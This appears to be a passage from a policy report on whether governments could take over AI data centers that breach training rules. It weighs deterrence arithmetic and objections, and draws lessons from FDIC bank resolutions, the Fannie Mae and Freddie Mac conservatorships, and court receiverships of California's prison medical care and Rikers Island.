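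Some Republicans also supported government stakes in AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) accused them of hypocrisy after years of calling Democrats socialists. President Trump was considering such stakes in November, when fears of an AI bubble had started a debate about bailouts. Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) objected from the right that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. Adam Thierer opposed state control more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership.

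A public stake would not solve the problem of a noncompliant data center, because a government can hold half a company's shares and leave its managers alone. It could even make enforcement harder, since every shutdown order would reduce the value of the government's own investment.

### Would the threat of takeover deter a breach?

The economic argument for takeover is that a milder penalty than closure can deter operators better if the authority is more likely to use it. Closing a data center hurts customers who have broken no rule, so officials may hesitate to do it, and an operator that expects this has less reason to comply.

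As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forbidden training run earns the owner $200 million. Closure would cost the owner $1 billion, but the authority closes the site after only one breach in ten. Takeover would cost the owner $500 million, and the authority carries it out after six breaches in ten.

| | Closure | Takeover | Takeover with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
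| Owner's loss if the authority acts | $1 billion | $500 million | $0 |
| Chance that it acts | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $300 million | $0 |
| Expected profit from the breach | $100 million | −$100 million | $200 million |

An owner who cares only about expected profit will break the rule when the gain exceeds the loss multiplied by its probability. With these numbers, closure deters the owner only if its probability is above 20%, and takeover only if its probability is above 40%. Takeover costs the owner half as much, so it must be more than twice as likely as closure to be the stronger deterrent.

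The weakest assumption is that takeover would be so much more likely than closure. The government appears never to have used its powers to run a nuclear plant or sell a dam, whereas FERC did revoke the Edenville licence. If the authority took over a site after only one breach in ten, the expected loss would be $50 million, half that of closure. A takeover law would probably need its own budget and a standby operator to make the 60% figure credible.

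Fines might deter just as well. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, ten days of defiance would cancel the $200 million gain. At the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day, it would take 200 days. Fines spare the customers and need no new manager, so an authority might impose them more readily than closure or takeover. But a rich developer that badly wanted to finish its training run might just pay. A takeover could stop the run even if the threat of one had failed to deter the developer, provided the manager controlled the right systems.

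The calculation also assumes that the same company gains from the breach and loses the site. At the example site, the AI developer would earn the $200 million, while the special-purpose vehicle that owns the building could lose control of it. The threat would then affect the developer indirectly, by giving the owner a reason to put stricter terms in the lease and monitor its tenant, although the owner might not be able to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

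Full compensation removes the deterrent, because if the government repays the owner's entire $500 million loss, the breach is worth $200 million again, however likely a takeover is. Partial compensation also weakens it. If the chance of takeover is 60%, the owner must lose more than about $333 million to be deterred, so the government could repay no more than about $167 million. An owner whose chips were rapidly losing value might welcome a takeover at a generous price. Under the law on compensation, the legislature may not be free to choose how much to repay.

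The Center for AI Policy's idea of compensating innocent parties avoids most of this problem, because the owner still bears its own loss when the government repays the smaller customers and lenders. But a lender that expects the government to cover its losses has less reason to check what its borrower is doing.

### Objections to a takeover power

**The regulator could end up inspecting itself.** An agency that ran a data center would have reasons to be lenient with it, because reporting a violation could embarrass the agency or cut the revenue that paid for the site's upkeep. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act creates this conflict by making the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for both the safety rules and the plant. New Consensus' plan creates it too, because the head of the new federal corporation would help choose which companies to designate, and the corporation would then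 run those that failed.

A legislature could reduce the conflict by having a court appoint the manager while the regulator kept inspecting the site. The manager would probably have to come from outside the agency anyway. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have barred people from senior posts at the agency it proposed if they had worked at a leading AI developer in the previous three years. Such a rule protects the agency's independence, but it excludes many people who know how to run a large computing cluster.

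**A government could misuse the power to take over a data center.** Taking over a site, unlike closing it, gives the government computing power and perhaps access to valuable models, so it has more reason to invent a violation. Mowshowitz worried that the 2024 bill gave officials too much discretion over permits, which an administration could use to block Elon Musk or shut out newcomers. He still thought that a president must be able to stop a dangerous AI project in an emergency. That argument supports letting the government stop a project more strongly than it supports letting the government run one.

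Some safeguards in the existing bills could carry over to a takeover law. The British amendment would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to notify Congress within three days and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. That delay would be more dangerous in a takeover, because a manager could copy the model weights within days and a court could not reliably undo that later. A takeover law would therefore need a judge's approval at the start or very soon after, and strict limits on what the manager could copy or use.

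**Investors might stay away.** The size of this effect depends largely on how often they expect the authority to make a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site is worth $5 billion and investors see a 1% chance each year of a wrongful takeover costing $500 million. The expected cost is $5 million a year, or 0.1% of the site's value. At a 10% chance it is 1% a year, which could matter a great deal to a project built on borrowed money. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, raised the concern about mistakes in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, saying that nobody had defined what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical.

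Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that controls can help the industry grow. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that developers able to shut down their systems would win customers from those that could not. His argument supports off switches but does not show that investors would accept a takeover power. Lenders might still prefer takeover to closure, since a working data center can keep paying its debts.

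**Takeovers could concentrate power.** Kyrylenko's objection to government stakes applies more strongly to a government that runs the machines. Selling the site quickly to a private company could also concentrate power. The largest cloud companies have the most experience running such sites and the money to buy them. *After the AI Crash* puts the biggest firms' cash and liquid assets at more than $350 billion. New Consensus notes that after First Republic Bank failed in 2023, most of its assets went to JPMorgan Chase, already the largest American bank. Selling one 100-megawatt site would have little effect on the market, but repeated sales to the same few buyers could have a larger one. An authority could exclude the largest companies from bidding, but might then have no qualified buyer.

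## Bank receivership and conservatorship: the procedure and its measured costs

American regulators have taken over failing banks thousands of times since the 1930s, so banking is the one industry in which takeovers are routine. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank and handles the affairs of banks that fail. A healthy bank is usually running the failed bank's branches within days. The government has held some failed financial firms for much longer, including hundreds of savings institutions after 1989 and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008. Those takeovers have been more expensive or harder to end.

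### How the FDIC closes a bank

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009) lists 13 grounds on which regulators may, but need not, put a bank under a conservator or receiver. Several concern a shortage of money or capital. Others concern conduct, including defying a final order, refusing an inspection, hiding the bank's books, breaking the law in a way that seriously harms depositors' interests, and being convicted of money laundering.

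In practice, regulators usually close banks for financial reasons. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, the authority that issued a bank's charter (its licence to operate) typically closes the bank when it is insolvent, critically short of capital or unable to meet withdrawals. A bank is critically short of capital once its tangible equity (roughly its physical and financial assets minus its debts) falls to 2% of its total assets, and regulators then generally have to close it within 90 days.

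A bank that defies an order but has plenty of capital faces no such deadline, so its regulator can keep negotiating. A law on data centers could set a deadline for takeover, for example 90 days after a court confirms a serious breach. This would make it harder for officials to delay and give operators more reason to believe the threat.

The FDIC looks for a buyer confidentially while the bank is still open, because news of the search could prompt depositors to withdraw their money. FDIC staff visit the bank to collect details of its loans, deposits, contracts and computer systems, and outside specialists value a sample of each type of asset. Approved bidders, usually healthy banks, sign a confidentiality agreement and study the records in an online data room. They submit sealed bids, ideally one or two weeks before the closing date. The process takes 90 days or less when a bank is short of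 capital, and far less when it runs out of cash. If the bank raises new money in the meantime, the FDIC calls off the sale.

These preparations depend on the bank's cooperation, because the FDIC asks the board to pass a resolution that lets bidders inspect the business. The directors of a failing bank have little to gain by refusing, but a solvent data center operator that disputed the alleged breach would want to keep its competitors out of the building. The authority might also have to give the operator notice of the breach and prove it in court, which would make a secret sale impossible.

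On closing day, the chartering authority revokes the charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes custody of the premises, records and loans, and works with the bank's employees to bring the accounts up to date. It then transfers whatever the buyer has agreed to take. This kind of sale, called a purchase and assumption, is the most common outcome. The buyer and the FDIC normally have up to 364 days afterwards to correct errors in the balances. If nobody makes an acceptable bid, the FDIC pays the insured depositors itself, generally on the next business day, and liquidates the bank.

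If there is no time to find a buyer, the FDIC can move the failed bank's business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank with a new board. The old directors lose their posts, as do the executives who contributed to the failure. A bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

The FDIC used this option for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which California's regulator closed on Friday 10 March 2023. As Carpenter and Contino recount, the FDIC first expected to pay off the insured depositors and liquidate the bank. It changed course over the weekend and opened a bridge bank on Monday, with all deposits available. First-Citizens Bank bought the business about two weeks later. Signature Bank, which New York closed two days after SVB, also became a bridge bank and went to Flagstar Bank.

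As a bank's receiver, the FDIC has strong powers over contracts. It can cancel a contract it considers burdensome, usually within 180 days, and owes the other party only direct damages, not lost profits. It can also hold suppliers to contracts it wants to keep. A clause that lets a supplier leave because a receiver was appointed is unenforceable. Even if the bank had already defaulted, the FDIC can stop the other party from ending the contract or repossessing property for 90 days, or 45 days if it is acting as conservator. Courts generally may not issue injunctions that interfere with the receiver's work.

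At the 100-megawatt example site, a receiver with powers like these could stop the electricity supplier, the cloud company and the company leasing out the chips from ending their contracts during the first three months. It could also cancel the AI developer's lease if the developer's training run had caused the breach, and would not owe the developer lost profits.

The FDIC pays claims in a fixed order and must pay each class in full before it pays the next. Its own administrative costs come first, followed by creditors with collateral, up to the value of that collateral. Depositors are third, and the FDIC takes the place of the insured depositors it has already paid. General creditors such as suppliers come next and typically lose everything. Holders of subordinated debt and then shareholders come last.

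Creditors have at least 90 days to file a claim, and the FDIC has 180 days to decide on it. If the FDIC rejects the claim, the creditor has 60 days to go to court. The receivership ends when the FDIC has disposed of the assets and made a final payment.

Data center customers do not have the priority that bank depositors have. A tenant that paid in advance would probably rank with the unsecured creditors, behind the lenders who financed the building and the chips.

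### The least-cost test

The FDIC normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million, of which $70 million is insured, and liquidating its assets would recover $75 million.

If the FDIC liquidates the bank, it pays the insured depositors $70 million and takes over their claim on the assets. It shares the $75 million in proceeds with the uninsured depositors in proportion to what each is owed, so it receives 70/90 of the proceeds, or about $58.3 million, and loses about $11.7 million.

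Suppose a healthy bank offers to take over all $90 million of deposits, so that uninsured depositors would lose nothing. It values the assets at $80 million and will pay a premium of $1 million for the deposit business. The FDIC would have to cover the remaining $9 million, which is less than $11.7 million, so it would choose the sale.

| | Liquidation | Sale with all deposits | Sale with insured deposits only |
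|---|---|---|---|
| Value available to cover deposits | $75 million | $81 million | $81 million |
| Shortfall against deposits of $90 million | $15 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| FDIC's loss | $11.7 million | $9 million | $7 million |
| Uninsured depositors' loss | $3.3 million | $0 | $2 million |

The last column shows what would happen if another bidder offered the same prices but took only the insured deposits. The uninsured depositors would then bear part of the shortfall, the FDIC's loss would fall to $7 million, and the FDIC would have to choose that bid. To win, the first bidder would have to raise its offer by more than $2 million. The example ignores the FDIC's own expenses.

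Both sales beat liquidation because the buyer values the working bank at $81 million, while its assets would fetch only $75 million if sold separately. An AI data center with power, cooling and paying tenants might also be worth more as a going concern than its used chips would be on their own.

The test itself would be harder to apply to data centers. It gives the FDIC a clear objective because the insurance fund bears the loss. A data center authority would first have to decide whose losses to minimise, and the highest bidder might be the one most willing to resume the forbidden work. Bank regulators address a similar danger by approving bidders before the auction, so only acceptable buyers compete on price.

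The Treasury Secretary can waive the least-cost test to prevent serious harm to the economy or financial stability. The Secretary must consult the president and have the support of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The Secretary did this for SVB and Signature, which allowed the FDIC to protect their uninsured depositors. Other banks pay for that protection through a special assessment, though the FDIC exempted those with less than $5 billion in assets.

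### How much bank failures have cost

In *The Losses Realized in Bank Failures* (1991), Christopher James measured the losses from 412 banks that failed between 1985 and mid-1988. He compared the book value of each bank's assets with what they eventually brought in. Losses averaged 30% of the failed bank's assets, and the direct expenses of closing a bank averaged 10%. Losses were lower when the FDIC sold a bank to another bank than when it liquidated one, which James took as evidence that liquidation destroys some of a working bank's value.

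That comparison could mislead, because the banks that attract buyers are often the better ones. Rosalind Bennett and Haluk Unal tried to correct for this in *The Effects of Resolution Methods and Industry Stress on the Loss on Assets from Bank Failures* (2014), using FDIC records from 1986 to 2007. They found that selling a failed bank to another bank reduced losses in calmer years but did not clearly do so when the whole industry was in distress.

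*Selling Failed Banks* (2017), by João Granja, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines who bought the banks that failed after the 2008 crisis. The FDIC lost an average of 28% of a failed bank's assets. Failed banks usually went to nearby banks with similar businesses, but when those banks were short of capital, the buyers tended to be more distant and less similar. The paper attributes part of the FDIC's losses to this poor matching. Sales of AI data centers could have the same problem, because a slump that put one operator in trouble would probably also leave its most likely buyers short of money.

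Most of a failed bank's losses come from bad loans that it made before the regulators arrived, so a 30% loss at failed banks does not mean that taking over a data center would destroy 30% of its value. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008–2013 crisis, notes that the bank's condition and the quality of its assets influence losses more than the sale or the receivership does. A profitable data center would not start with such losses. James's 10% for direct expenses is closer to the cost of the takeover itself, and would come to $500 million on a site worth $5 billion. This is only a rough guide, since most of the banks in his sample were small and paid for services that a data center would not need.

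The failures of 2023 cost much less in proportion to the banks' assets. The FDIC first estimated its losses at $20 billion for SVB, $2.5 billion for Signature and $13 billion for First Republic. The three banks together held about $532 billion in assets, so the estimated loss was about 7%. Most of their borrowers could still pay, and their main trouble was that rising interest rates had reduced the market value of their bonds and loans while depositors were leaving.

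The estimates have changed considerably since then. In November 2023 the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023) reported a loss of $18.7 billion on SVB and Signature together, including $16.3 billion from protecting uninsured depositors. By March 2024 the FDIC had raised these figures to $22.5 billion and $19.2 billion. It then lowered its estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors in 2024 and again in 2025, according to the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report*. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) put that cost at $16.7 billion in July 2026.

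The FDIC will determine the final cost when it ends the two receiverships (Federal Register, 2025). The agency has decades of practice and still could not settle the cost of a bank failure within three years, so an authority should not expect to know in advance what taking over an AI data center will cost.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly for housing. A total of 1,043 thrifts, with combined assets of more than $500 billion, failed between 1985 and 1995. Their failure cost taxpayers $124 billion and the thrift industry $29 billion, according to figures that Carpenter and Contino cite. The combined cost was about 30% of the failed thrifts' assets, similar to James's figure for banks.

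Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), a temporary agency, in August 1989 to deal with the failures. The RTC resolved nearly 750 thrifts before it closed at the end of 1995. It usually ran a failed thrift under conservatorship before selling or liquidating it, so its record is the best available evidence on what happens when a government runs many failed financial firms.

Conservatorship gave the RTC time and direct control of each thrift's deposit and loan systems. The RTC could therefore sell the branches separately to different buyers, which brought in smaller bidders. The FDIC finds this more difficult with a bank still operating under its own managers. The appointed manager of a data center might similarly benefit from a few months in charge of the control plane. The manager could use that time to separate the lawful tenants from the one that broke the rules and offer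 buyers only the acceptable part of the business.

But delay also cost the RTC money. Customers and employees of a thrift in conservatorship knew that it might soon close, and many could go elsewhere. Unsold loans and property piled up and had to be managed until they sold. Investors hesitated to buy because they expected later government sales to push prices down. Borrowers also pressed the FDIC, which was managing a similar stock of assets, for easier terms. The tenants of a government-run data center might similarly press for cheap computing.

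In 1990 the RTC and the thrift regulator started an Accelerated Resolution Program, which tried to get better prices by selling some thrifts before they entered conservatorship. Congress then made the delays worse by letting the RTC's funding for losses lapse from April 1992 to December 1993. For most of that time the agency had to keep running thrifts it could not afford to close.

The value a thrift lost with each month of conservatorship is hard to measure because the RTC could sell the most attractive thrifts first, so those that stayed longest were probably worse to begin with. Senior FDIC staff were still convinced that delay reduced value, and after the crisis they adopted a policy of selling a failed bank's assets on closing day or soon afterwards. The FDIC now very rarely acts as a conservator. The former thrift regulator appointed it to that role twice, and the regulator of national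 banks and the state regulators never have.

The problem would be worse for a data center manager if tenants left, because idle chips earn nothing, whereas a good loan keeps earning interest until it is sold.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Congress created their regulator, FHFA, in July 2008 and modelled its powers on the FDIC's. FHFA took control of both companies two months later.

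The Treasury kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac solvent. Under agreements with no expiry date, it promised to cover any amount by which each company's liabilities exceeded its assets at the end of a quarter, up to a limit. In return it received senior preferred stock, which pays a 10% annual dividend and ranks ahead of all other shares. It also received warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock at a nominal price, according to the Treasury Department's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026). FHFA's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) records that the companies have drawn $191.5 billion, nearly all of it by mid-2012, and can still draw $254.1 billion.

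In August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10% dividend with what became known as the profit sweep. Each company had to pay the Treasury all of its net worth above a small reserve, which started at $3 billion and was due to shrink to zero. For example, a company that earned $20 billion in a year and owed a $10 billion dividend would have kept $10 billion under the old terms, but nothing under the sweep once its reserve was full. Shareholders sued, and the companies could not build up the capital they would need to operate independently.

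The Treasury and FHFA relaxed the sweep in 2019 and suspended it in 2021. The companies may now keep their profits until they meet their capital requirements. But every dollar they keep raises the Treasury's liquidation preference, the amount it would receive ahead of other shareholders if the companies were wound up. In the year to September 2025, this preference grew by $26.8 billion, to $360.3 billion.

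Both companies are profitable. Fannie Mae earned $14.4 billion in 2025 and Freddie Mac $10.7 billion, and Fannie Mae (2026) reported $4.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025 they had combined equity of $179.4 billion, but neither met its minimum capital requirement, partly because the Treasury's preferred stock does not count towards it. Freddie Mac's shortfall grew during the year because its requirement rose faster than its equity.

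The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show no sign of ending soon. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would probably take up the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By November the effort to return the two companies to private control had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus 2026).

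### Why a temporary measure has lasted 18 years

The profit sweep explains part of the delay, because from 2012 to 2019 it kept the companies from saving enough to leave conservatorship. But the Treasury and FHFA wrote the agreements and have amended them several times, so they could reduce the Treasury's claim or convert it into ordinary shares if they wanted the companies to leave.

Another reason is that Congress never decided what should replace the conservatorships. The Treasury describes its support as a way to keep the companies working while Congress and the administration settle the future of housing finance. Congress has passed no law to end the arrangement in eighteen years, although House Republicans were drafting one in February 2026. Caution is also a reason, because the two companies guarantee about $6.5 trillion of securities backed by single-family mortgages, and a badly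 managed exit could make mortgages more expensive.

The government has also found the companies useful. In 2011 Congress paid for a payroll tax cut by raising the fees the companies charge for guaranteeing mortgages. It later extended the increase to 2032, and the extra fees brought the Treasury $6.4 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. In January 2026, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing-Finance Reform*, Bessent confirmed that President Trump had directed the companies to buy $200 billion of mortgage securities. Experts at an industry conference a month later thought the White House might be losing interest in releasing the companies from conservatorship, according to Inside Mortgage Finance.

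Georgetown University's Steers Center argues that a supposed "time-out" became a politically convenient way of running the companies. This seems the most convincing explanation for why the conservatorships have continued since 2019. The officials who could end them would give up income and influence by doing so, and mortgage lending continues if they do nothing. The shareholders bear much of the cost of waiting but cannot end the arrangement themselves. The agreements now require consent from the Treasury, the largest beneficiary, for most ways of leaving conservatorship.

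An AI data center would be much easier to return to its owner than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are central to the mortgage market. But a government might find the data center's computing power just as useful, and a conservator could keep finding reasons to retain control. A takeover law could reduce this risk by setting a firm end date, as Congress did for bridge banks. It could also require the manager to hold the site's profits for the owner and let a court, rather than the agency in charge, decide when the operator had met the conditions for return.

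Long control can also affect the staff. FHFA leaves daily operations to the companies' own managers, but in August 2026 the administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). Such dismissals might lead engineers at a data center under government control to leave for a competitor.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have kept operating throughout their conservatorship, and the Treasury has received roughly $300 billion in dividends from them, far more than it paid in. This is fairly strong evidence that a conservator can run a complicated business for years with most of its existing staff. However, the companies did not resist the conservator's authority over their operations, and they had almost unlimited funding.

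### What banks have that data centers lack

The FDIC can act quickly because its funding is already in place. Banks pay regular premiums into its insurance fund, and if the fund runs out, the FDIC has standing authority to borrow from the Treasury without first asking Congress for money. No such fund exists for data centers. An agency that took one over would depend on the operator's revenue or a special appropriation, and the experience of the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) shows that a takeover can go badly when an appropriation is late.

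The FDIC also has permanent staff who know the work, but they are hard to keep when failures are rare. Twenty-five banks failed from 2001 to 2007, and another 25 failed in 2008. When failures were few, the agency ran simulations of large failures and trained employees from other departments to help in a crisis. Long and demoralising staff cuts in the 1990s had taught it not to hire permanent staff for temporary work. Data center takeovers would probably be much rarer than bank failures, so a government would struggle to justify a full-time team. It would do better to keep contracts with several companies that already run such sites.

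Supervision also gives the FDIC a head start. Examiners inspect banks regularly, and banks report their finances in a standard form, so regulators know a great deal about a bank before they close it. The FDIC still has to send people to study the bank's contracts and computer systems. Similarly, the regulator of an AI data center might know how much power the site uses and how many chips it holds, but not who has the passwords to the control plane. Close supervision may also make an agency hesitate to close a bank whose failure would expose the agency's own mistakes. Congress recently responded by requiring a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank. A similar rule would suit an agency that took over a site it had licensed.

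The United States has thousands of banks, and many of them could absorb a small competitor. When bidders are scarce, the FDIC can let several banks bid together for different parts of the business. It can also agree to share future losses, as it often did after 2008, when buyers bore 20% or more of the losses on the loans these agreements covered. Investors can get preliminary approval for a bank charter before a suitable bank fails. A data center authority could copy all these methods, but far fewer companies could run a 100-megawatt AI site.

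Most importantly, a bank consists largely of records, which a buyer can leave on the old computer system and move to its own system months later. An AI data center needs skilled people from the first hour, and its new operator may depend on software and suppliers that the old operator controls. The speed of bank takeovers is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a data center could change hands.

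Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extends the FDIC's methods to large financial firms that are not insured banks. It lets the government put such a firm under FDIC receivership if an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage financial stability. The firm must be in default or in danger of it, so defying a regulator is not enough. If the firm's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision, and the receivership goes ahead if the court does not rule in time. The government has never used this power. When SVB failed, its parent company went through ordinary bankruptcy.

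Title I of the same act has had more practical effect. It requires the largest bank holding companies, and certain other financial firms, to write plans for their own orderly failure, often called living wills. A data center's licence could require its operator to prepare a similar plan. The plan would list the essential staff and suppliers, identify the off-site systems a new manager would need, and explain how to stop one tenant's work without disturbing the others. The operator would have to write and test it before any dispute began, while it still had a reason to cooperate.

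## Court-appointed receivers and administrators

A bank's receiver takes over under a statute written for the purpose, often within days. Courts move more slowly, but they have appointed outside managers for institutions that would not or could not obey orders, which is the problem a noncompliant data center would present. Federal judges have appointed such managers for California's prisons, New York City's jails and the water system of Jackson, Mississippi. The British energy supplier Bulb, by contrast, went into special administration because it had run out of money.

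### How a US court appoints a receiver

American courts have a general power, called equity, to order people to act or to stop acting when damages would not put a wrong right. Appointing a receiver is one of its strongest uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Appointment of Receiver* (2005), the ruling that took medical care away from the state's prison department, set out the test that judges now apply to public institutions. It has seven questions:

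- Is there grave and immediate harm, or a threat of it, to the people suing?
- Have less extreme measures failed, or would they be futile?
- Would insisting on the existing orders lead only to confrontation and delay?
- Does the institution lack leaders who could turn it around in a reasonable time?
- Is there bad faith?
- Is the institution wasting resources?
- Is a receiver likely to provide a fairly quick and efficient remedy?

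The first two count most. Disobedience alone may not be enough to justify a receivership. The California ruling cites a District of Columbia case in which an appeals court reversed one because the trial judge had considered only the defendant's history of ignoring orders.

To answer the second question, Judge Thelton Henderson considered the alternatives to a receiver. He thought contempt penalties would only prolong the failure, because the state admitted it could not cope. A special master, who can only monitor and recommend, would add little to the court experts whose advice the state had already failed to follow. Cutting off the department's money would hurt the patients. Closing prisons or releasing prisoners would burden the state more than a receiver would. A federal statute on prison lawsuits also required him to use the least intrusive remedy that would correct the violation.

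At the 100-megawatt example site, a judge might agree that a receiver is milder than closure. But the authority would have to show grave harm, which is harder when the danger is what a model might do later. It would probably also have to try fines first. Fines have little effect on a city or state because taxpayers pay them, but a data center's shareholders would bear the loss themselves. A solvent private operator could therefore argue that a lesser remedy still had a good chance of working.

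A judge can give a receiver very wide powers. The same court's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) transferred all the prison secretary's powers over medical care to the receiver. He could hire, fire and discipline staff, set the medical budget, buy and sell equipment, renegotiate contracts and enter any prison without notice. If a state law or a contract clearly blocked his work and he had no adequate alternative, he could ask the judge to waive it. Anyone who obstructed him risked contempt proceedings.

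The receiver and his staff had the same legal immunity as the court, and the state had to indemnify them. The state also had to pay for everything, including the receiver's salary and an initial operating fund of $750,000. An engineer or executive would probably want similar protection before agreeing to run someone else's data center.

The order set no end date for the receivership, which would last until the judge found that the state had the "will, capacity, and leadership" to provide adequate care itself. The receiver had to produce a plan with a timetable and measures of progress, hand back parts of the system as the state became able to run them, and write a plan for governing the system after he left.

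### Medical care in California's prisons

Prisoners sued California over medical care in 2001. The state settled the next year and promised new medical procedures, but it failed to carry them out and then failed to comply with a second agreed order, issued in 2004. Judge Thelton Henderson found that a prisoner died needlessly every six or seven days on average. About 80% of senior management posts in the prison health division were vacant. The state did not oppose a receivership, and the first receiver started work in April 2006.

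He and his successor, J. Clark Kelso, spent heavily. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2023) reports that the receiver used waivers of state law to raise medical salaries by 5% to 64%. Doctors' base pay rose from $150,000 to as much as $300,000. The state also authorised about $1.5 billion for clinics, $900 million for a prison hospital and $400 million for electronic health records.

| In 2022 dollars | 2005–06 | 2021–22 |
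|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on prison medical care | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Spending per prisoner | $7,400 | $32,700 |
| Health care positions per 100 prisoners | 3 | 15 |

The receiver's office itself cost little by comparison. Kelso (2026), in *Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*, put his office's expenses at $827,592 for the first four months of 2026. At that rate the office costs about $2.5 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $3.1 billion the state now spends on prison medical care. Nearly all the money went to the care itself, which the state had underfunded or managed badly for years.

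The receiver also could not control everything that made care inadequate. In 2009 a separate panel of three federal judges ruled that overcrowding was the main cause and ordered the state to reduce the prison population from about 188% of design capacity to 137.5%. The Supreme Court upheld the order. A data center manager would face a similar limit if the receivership did not cover the control plane.

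Care has improved, though it is hard to say by how much. *Analysis of 2023 California Correctional Health Care Services Mortality Reviews* (Imai, 2025) called the receivership's work "transformational", but Imai is a consultant to the receivership. The prison population fell by 44% between 2006 and 2023, so comparing the number of deaths before and after is a poor measure of improvement. In October 2023, 17 years into the receivership, independent inspections by the state's inspector general rated care adequate at 23 prisons, inadequate at 11 and proficient, the top grade, at none.

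California asked a court to end the receivership, but the court refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2010 (Correctional News, *U.S. Court Upholds Receivership for State Prison Medical Care*, 2010). In 2015 the receiver began returning control of medical care to the state, one prison at a time. Before each return, he reviews about 25 indicators of care and meets the prisoners' lawyers and the prison department. By June 2026 he had returned care at 31 prisons, three of which have since closed, and still controlled it at three others. The state must also take back the headquarters functions and change its laws so that it no longer depends on the court's waivers.

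One of the latest returns was the prison hospital, on 3 March 2026. In a report issued within the same four months, the inspector general rated care there inadequate on both main measures. The decision may still have been right, because the inspections do not decide whether care meets the constitutional standard, as the California Office of the Inspector General's *California Medical Facility Cycle 7 Medical Inspection Report* (2024) explains. But the rating shows how much the receiver's judgement matters, even when there are many indicators.

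California's prisons also provide a rough comparison between a receiver and a monitor. In 1995 a different federal court began supervising mental health care in the same prisons through a special master. Thirty years later the state was still violating several of that court's orders, although the court had collected $155 million in fines for unfilled posts. A receiver replaced the special master in September 2025, and the receiver's plan is expected to take five to seven years. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) notes that a special master can only report a vacancy and recommend a remedy, whereas a receiver can hire someone. The comparison favours receivers only modestly, because mental health staff may be harder to recruit than other medical staff and the medical receivership is still unfinished after 20 years.

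Judges still order receiverships. In February 2026, a federal court ordered one for medical care in Arizona's prisons (Clarke, 2026, *Federal Court Places Medical Care in Arizona Prisons Under Receivership*).

### Rikers Island

New York's case is about violence by jail staff, mostly at the Rikers Island complex. Detainees sued in 2012, and in 2015 the city accepted a settlement with hundreds of provisions and a court-appointed monitor. The monitor's team filed more than 50 reports and made over 700 recommendations. The court added four more orders, all with the city's consent. In November 2024 the court held the city in contempt of 18 provisions. By then, guards were using force at a higher rate than in 2015.

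In *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, Chief Judge Swain (2025) applied the seven factors from California and found that six favoured a receiver. She rejected fines because taxpayers would pay them and because the city was already paying large sums to injured detainees without changing its conduct. She also found that jailing officials would not repair the system. She made no finding on bad faith, since conditions were unconstitutional regardless of motive.

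The city proposed giving the extra powers to its own jail commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, instead, with five more years in office. Swain praised the commissioner's work but refused, because the commissioner would still have reported to the mayor on other matters and Swain wanted someone entirely independent of the city. An operator facing a takeover would probably respond the same way, by proposing one of its own executives as manager, and Swain's reasoning would be a good basis for refusing.

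Swain compromised by letting the commissioner keep her job but giving the final say on the 18 provisions to a "remediation manager" who answers only to the court. The manager has powers similar to a receiver's, but Law360's *Judge Opts For 'Remedial Manager' To Reform Rikers Jail* reported that they are narrower than those some receivers have had. In January 2026 the court appointed Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prison system. That system held about 1,550 people at its recent peak, whereas Rikers held 6,878 in December 2025, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Federal judge appoints former Vermont DOC boss to take over Rikers Island*. Someone who has run a large AI cluster and is free to take over another is probably even harder to find than someone who has run a large jail system and would agree to take over Rikers.

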